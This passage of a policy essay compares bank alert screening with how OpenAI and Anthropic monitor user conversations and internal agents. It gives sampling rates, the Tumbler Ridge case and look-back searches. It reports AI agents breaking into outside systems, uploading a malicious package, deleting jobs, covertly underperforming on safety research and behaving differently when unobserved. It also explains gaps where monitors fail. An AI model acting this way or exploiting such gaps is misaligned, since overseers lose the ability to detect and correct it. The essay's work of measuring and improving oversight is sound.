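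A large bank might have enough cases. U.S. Bank received about 340 subpoenas and similar demands a month in 2010. If 5% of them had concerned suspicious activity that the bank had not reported, there would have been about 200 such cases a year, slightly more than the 175 interval cancers in the whole MASAI trial. Smaller banks would have to pool their results, which a supervisor could organize.

If an investigator could recognize misses in a sample of discarded alerts, a trial is a slow and expensive way to count them. A trial is more useful when a filter changes how people work. The Swedish radiologists saw the AI's scores and had fewer scans to read, and rereading the cleared scans would not have shown whether AI support made them better or worse readers. Similarly, rechecking discarded alerts would not show whether investigators work better or worse when an AI agent gives them a draft.

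Banks would want to know beforehand how a supervisor would treat a trial that exposed missed reports. The US agencies partly addressed this in 2018, when they promised not to assume automatically that the old process was deficient. A supervisor could add conditions, for example that the control group gets at least the bank's current level of monitoring, that the bank reports everything suspicious it finds in either group, and that the trial stops early if one filter is clearly worse.

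**Feedback from police.** A woman who is called back after screening has further tests, and the program learns whether she had cancer, but a bank that files a suspicious activity report rarely learns what came of it. FinCEN could send banks brief feedback on a random sample of their reports, such as whether an investigator used the report and whether it contributed to a case. The sample should be random because police might otherwise comment only on the reports that helped them.

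A bank supervisor could ask for such feedback but could not order police to provide it, and some investigations would have to stay secret. The feedback would give banks better labels for training their models, but it would not reveal misses directly, since police cannot assess a report that the bank never filed.

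## AI companies that screen their own models' activity

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, handle far more text than their staff could read, so they use software to choose what people review. They screen users' conversations for signs of planned violence, fraud or weapons development. They also screen the work of AI agents inside the company for unauthorized actions, such as breaking into another organization's computers. Some cases that the software misses come to light later without review, as missed tumors do, but a missed plan for an attack may be discovered only after people have died.

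### How a conversation reaches a person

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for signs of possible violence on ChatGPT. Classifiers (software that sorts text into categories), other AI models and lists of known harmful material flag an account or conversation. Trained staff assess it in context and may ban the user, pass the case on for closer review, dismiss it or give it a low priority. A few cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

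Anthropic described a similar step for Claude in 2025. A language model summarizes what a user did and assigns it to a tier of harm, and the tier determines what people review. The researchers also instructed the model to look for harmful behavior not on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor its own agents as well. After an agent has worked, a monitor reads some or all of the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning and actions. The security blog ai.rud.is analyzes the company's risk report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and gives the share of each type of internal traffic that monitors read.

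| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Agents' reasoning in common agent software | All |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other reasoning that involves the use of tools | 5% |
| Other traffic that involves the use of tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes likely false alarms, and about 50 transcripts a week reach Anthropic's researchers.

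According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if the monitor samples each call to a model independently, it has an 86% chance of reading at least one call from a run of 1,000. But if the harmful part took only five calls, the chance of reading any of those is about 1%. The sampling percentages describe the system in mid-July. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, but it gave no new sampling percentages.

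### Many counts of bans, few of misses

The companies mostly publish figures on what they caught. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 a year earlier (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those, or about 11%. In the second half of 2025, it reversed 1,700 of 52,000 appealed bans, or about 3%. Appeals are useful evidence of false alarms but not of missed cases, because users whose plans the classifier missed were not banned.

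Both companies also count the reports of child sexual abuse material they send to the US clearinghouse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from matching files against known images. Like sanctions screening, this matching is easier to test than judgments about a conversation.

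Neither company's transparency page shows how many conversations the classifiers flagged, how many of the flagged conversations were read by a person, or how many dangerous conversations the classifiers missed. OpenAI's page also doesn't show how often the company itself went to the police. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no error rates and refers readers to separate data files.

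Most of the public evidence of what these monitors miss comes from incidents and special tests. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that the company's monitors mostly failed to catch a model that was doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by the research group GovAI, argues that the figures companies release don't let outsiders judge how well the monitoring works. It asks companies to report the share of agent activity they monitor and the share of planted cases that reach a human reviewer. The second figure would estimate recall, which no bank in the earlier cases published either.

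### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canadian ministers. Software detected the account, and reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her, because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning."

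The account met the software's threshold for human review but not the staff's much higher threshold for calling the police. A more sensitive classifier would therefore not have changed the result in June. It would have sent reviewers more accounts, which might have left them less time for this one.

A lawsuit on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old gives a different account of the human decision. According to Michigan Public (2026), the complaint alleges that the software flagged "gun violence activity and planning," that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. These allegations are unproven. If they are true, the reviewers judged the case correctly but lacked the power to act on it, much like the tuning committee at U.S. Bank, and clearer referral criteria would not fix that problem. OpenAI's strategy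 chief, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritize safety (MobileSyrup, 2026).

The software did miss a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The complaint alleges that she used it to continue her earlier conversations. The ban may therefore have moved her from an account that staff had read to one they didn't know about.

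In the months before the attack, OpenAI had already brought in mental health and law enforcement experts and loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria. After meeting the ministers, the company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic assessments of the thresholds its software uses for violence.

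The promise about thresholds is sensible, but it concerns the part of the process that worked in June. To test the staff's threshold, OpenAI would have to reread accounts that reviewers had banned without a referral. Suppose reviewers had banned 2,000 accounts for violence under the old criteria and referred 20. If an independent team reread 200 of the other 1,980 and found two that met the new criteria, OpenAI could expect about 20 among the 1,980, as many as it had referred. The company already has a list of the banned accounts, so this would take far less work than searching ordinary conversations. O'Leary's letter does not mention applying the new criteria to old bans.

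A lower threshold for referrals can also cause harm. A suspicious activity report goes into a government database, and most customers never notice. A call to the police about a violent conversation may bring officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. OpenAI therefore has better reasons than a bank to accept missing some cases at this stage, but it still needs to know how many it misses.

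Banks also have a legal standard for reporting, while OpenAI wrote its own. The courts may now develop the law. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) counts 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the Tumbler Ridge shooting, after families of seven victims had sued in April. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California (*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, Tech Times UK, 2026). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. She said in a September statement that OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

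### When one conversation in a million is dangerous

The bank examples assumed that about 1% of discarded items deserved a report. Suppose instead that a chat service handles 100 million conversations a month and that one in a million, or 100, comes from someone who is really planning violence. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.01 of them on average, so 99 samples in 100 would contain none. Under the rule of three, finding none would rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. For a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous conversation, people would have to read about 3 million conversations, which would take 50,000 hours at a minute each.

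Flagging more conversations doesn't solve the problem. A classifier that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000 would still send reviewers about 100,000 harmless ones.

Sampling by score band helps, but only near the threshold. In this invented month, reviewers read 10,000 conversations from each band.

| Score band | Conversations | Dangerous | Expected finds in 10,000 reviews |
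|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to reviewers | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Just under the line | 100,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Middle | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Bottom | 98,890,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

Finding two dangerous conversations just under the line would be a rough but useful sign that about 20 lie there. A slower, more capable model could read all one million conversations in the middle band and send the 1,000 most worrying to human reviewers. This would find only the dangers that the second model detects.

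For the bottom band, the company has to rely mostly on planted cases. If testers write 300 dangerous conversations and 285 reach a reviewer, recall for those cases is 95%, with an interval from about 92% to 97%. People who did not build the classifier should write some of them. They should include conversations that develop slowly over weeks and ones that never mention a target or a date. The reviewers should not know which cases are planted, so that the test also measures how many of them staff would refer to the police. (A supervisor has to stop those referrals before they leave the building.)

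AI companies can also check their software against actual cases it missed, as Bank of America could using law enforcement inquiries. OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. For each user named, the company could record whether its software had flagged the account before the request arrived and, if so, what staff decided. Many requests have nothing to do with violence, but repeated low scores for violent users would reveal a weakness in the software.

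A random sample is still useful for more common harms. If one conversation in 1,000 is part of a scam, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten.

### Coverage inventories and look-backs

Activity that the classifiers never examined falls outside every score band. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic did not consider these platforms in the risk report it published in February 2026, while the filters were off.

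The company then had a Claude model read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

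The sample of 30 was too small for the group that needed the most care. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired a hostile person, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had a good excuse for asking about pathogens. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to 35 of the 378 could have been harmful at the usual 95% confidence level. Staff could have read all 378 in a few days.

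A second look-back began with an incomplete list of tests. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to its first account, it began the search on July 23 and found three break-ins at outside organizations the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, staff found more tests with internet access, including a fourth break-in from January.

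Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but with only four known cases, the 95% interval for the search's recall starts at about 40%. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A human review of transcripts that Claude cleared, and of some that the first scan did not flag, would be a better test of the search.

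Still, no bank in the earlier cases conducted a look-back on this scale. U.S. Bank's look-back covered selected six-month periods because people had to do the reading. Language models make it practical to search everything a company has kept, although the quality of the results depends on the model.

A regular coverage inventory would be a newer practice. It would list every place where the company's models run, who can switch off monitoring there, and when someone last checked that transcripts were arriving. TD Bank could have checked its monitoring system against its ledgers. An AI company's nearest equivalent to a ledger is its record of the computing power its servers use, since a model can't run without using some.

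Such a comparison might have revealed another gap that ai.rud.is describes. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

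### Sampling what the monitors cleared

Anthropic already selects a random fraction of some internal traffic for its monitors to read. Below-threshold testing would instead have people judge a sample of the transcripts that the monitors read and cleared. Neither company appears to publish results from such a test, for agents or users.

Some cases that don't begin with a classifier could also help. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described human investigators who search particular services for particular harms, such as scams. For each scam they find, the company could look up the score its classifiers had given the account involved.

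### Reviewers' time and the pause button

About 50 transcripts reach Anthropic's researchers each week. That number may reflect how much suspicious activity there is or how much the researchers have time to read, and readers can't tell which from the published number alone. A bank examiner would ask how Anthropic chose the second-stage filter's settings and whether the number rises when agents do more work.

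Anthropic has described a similar shortage of reviewers for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic wrote that a person had to judge each environment its software flagged, and that flaws began to appear faster than it could fix them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so models kept training in faulty environments.

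The company responded in April by freezing changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. After the summer's incidents it paused higher-risk environments again, and at the end of August some were still paused, awaiting manual review.

When U.S. Bank had too few investigators, it suppressed alerts because it could not stop its customers from making payments. An AI company can stop its own agents, so it could adopt a rule to slow their activity when the review queue exceeds a set length, without changing the alert threshold. That rule would be hard to apply to users' conversations, where the company would have to hire reviewers or restrict the service.

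### Validators from outside and rival models

METR has already done some of the work of an independent validator. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed an unredacted version of a company report on whether a Claude model might undermine the company's work. A METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Under an agreement announced in September, METR is investigating the four break-ins. It has wide access to transcripts, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

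This is better access than many bank validators get, but it depends on the company's consent. Effective challenge also requires enough authority to force a change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft. The review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which the company published and called fair. The exercise was useful, but the reviewer was one of the models under review. An outside validator could also test the classifiers that screen users, which METR's published work hardly covers.

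A challenger model from another developer would address a weakness that Anthropic found in its own monitoring. Anthropic tested its monitors on the break-ins and found that one type, which reads an agent's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed because the model's reasoning firmly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reports that the monitors caught the other incidents and that its new real-time blocking monitors catch such behavior reliably.

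A monitor from the same model family may be unusually easy to mislead in this way, because the two models may share reasoning patterns as well as training data. A monitor from another developer might not be misled by the same excuse, but it still could be if that excuse would mislead most language models.

Anthropic's tests also suggest a cheaper challenger. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. A company could therefore run one monitor on the full transcript and another on the actions alone, and have people read the transcripts on which the monitors disagree. It could also use an outside model without sending transcripts to a competitor by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers.

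### Where the comparison with banks is weaker

A model may behave differently when it expects to be watched. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm after being told that no outside observer would see its answers. An agent that recognizes monitoring could behave well when monitored and badly elsewhere, which would make the monitored sample misleading.

Money launderers also adapt, for example by splitting cash deposits into smaller amounts, so banks keep their monitoring thresholds secret. Anthropic similarly left some weaknesses of its monitoring out of its public report, partly so that future models wouldn't train on descriptions of them. The company has an advantage over a bank because it can test its monitor without running the agent. Testers can add a harmful action to an old transcript, so the agent has no chance to notice the test.

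But unlike a bank screening for money laundering, an AI company also shapes the behavior it monitors. If it trains a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, the model may learn to hide the behavior. For this reason, Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid rewarding evasion. Monitors that aren't used in training are better suited to measuring missed cases.

Privacy limits what a company can sample from its users. Staff who review a sample of 10,000 conversations will read about illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and nearly all the people involved will have done nothing wrong. Bank investigators also look at innocent customers' payments, but payments usually reveal less. The company can have software remove names before anyone reads a conversation, and it can test its screening with planted cases, which expose nobody. It can also have staff read mostly conversations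 that fall just below the threshold for review, where it has some reason to look.

How long a company keeps conversations also affects what it can detect and review. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who had expected it to keep none. This should improve detection, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. But a company that deletes conversations after 30 days can't include them in a later look-back, and in the Tumbler Ridge case eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

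### Auditors and examiners

No examiner with powers like the OCC's, which include demanding a bank's records, supervises these companies' monitoring. In the summer of 2026, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents were the only ones (there was a fourth) and which periods and models its review of 141,006 test runs covered.

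In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a related doubt about Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably reveal a model that was behaving very badly. He notes that the company found the break-ins only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. An examiner might have asked for that review sooner, although the OCC took years to discover the caps at U.S. Bank.

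US states have begun to fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Bank of America's penalties in October 2026 were more than a thousand times that amount. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice.

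Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors check only whether staff handled the flagged transcripts properly, they will repeat the mistake of an auditor who ignores the alerts that software closed. They could instead ask for the coverage inventory, plant their own test cases and draw their own sample of cleared transcripts.

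The EU's powers over ChatGPT will begin earlier. The European Commission has designated it a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The rules require regular audits, and fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. Researchers also gain a right to publicly accessible data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU*. That right doesn't extend to private conversations that a classifier cleared, so checking those will be mainly up to the auditors and the Commission. The designation doesn't cover agents working inside an AI company.

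These laws could discourage testing if a company expects every miss it finds to become evidence in a lawsuit. A state could give AI developers an assurance like the one US bank regulators gave in 2018 about trials of new software. The assurance could cover misses that developers find in their own samples, provided they report the results to the auditor and correct the threshold.
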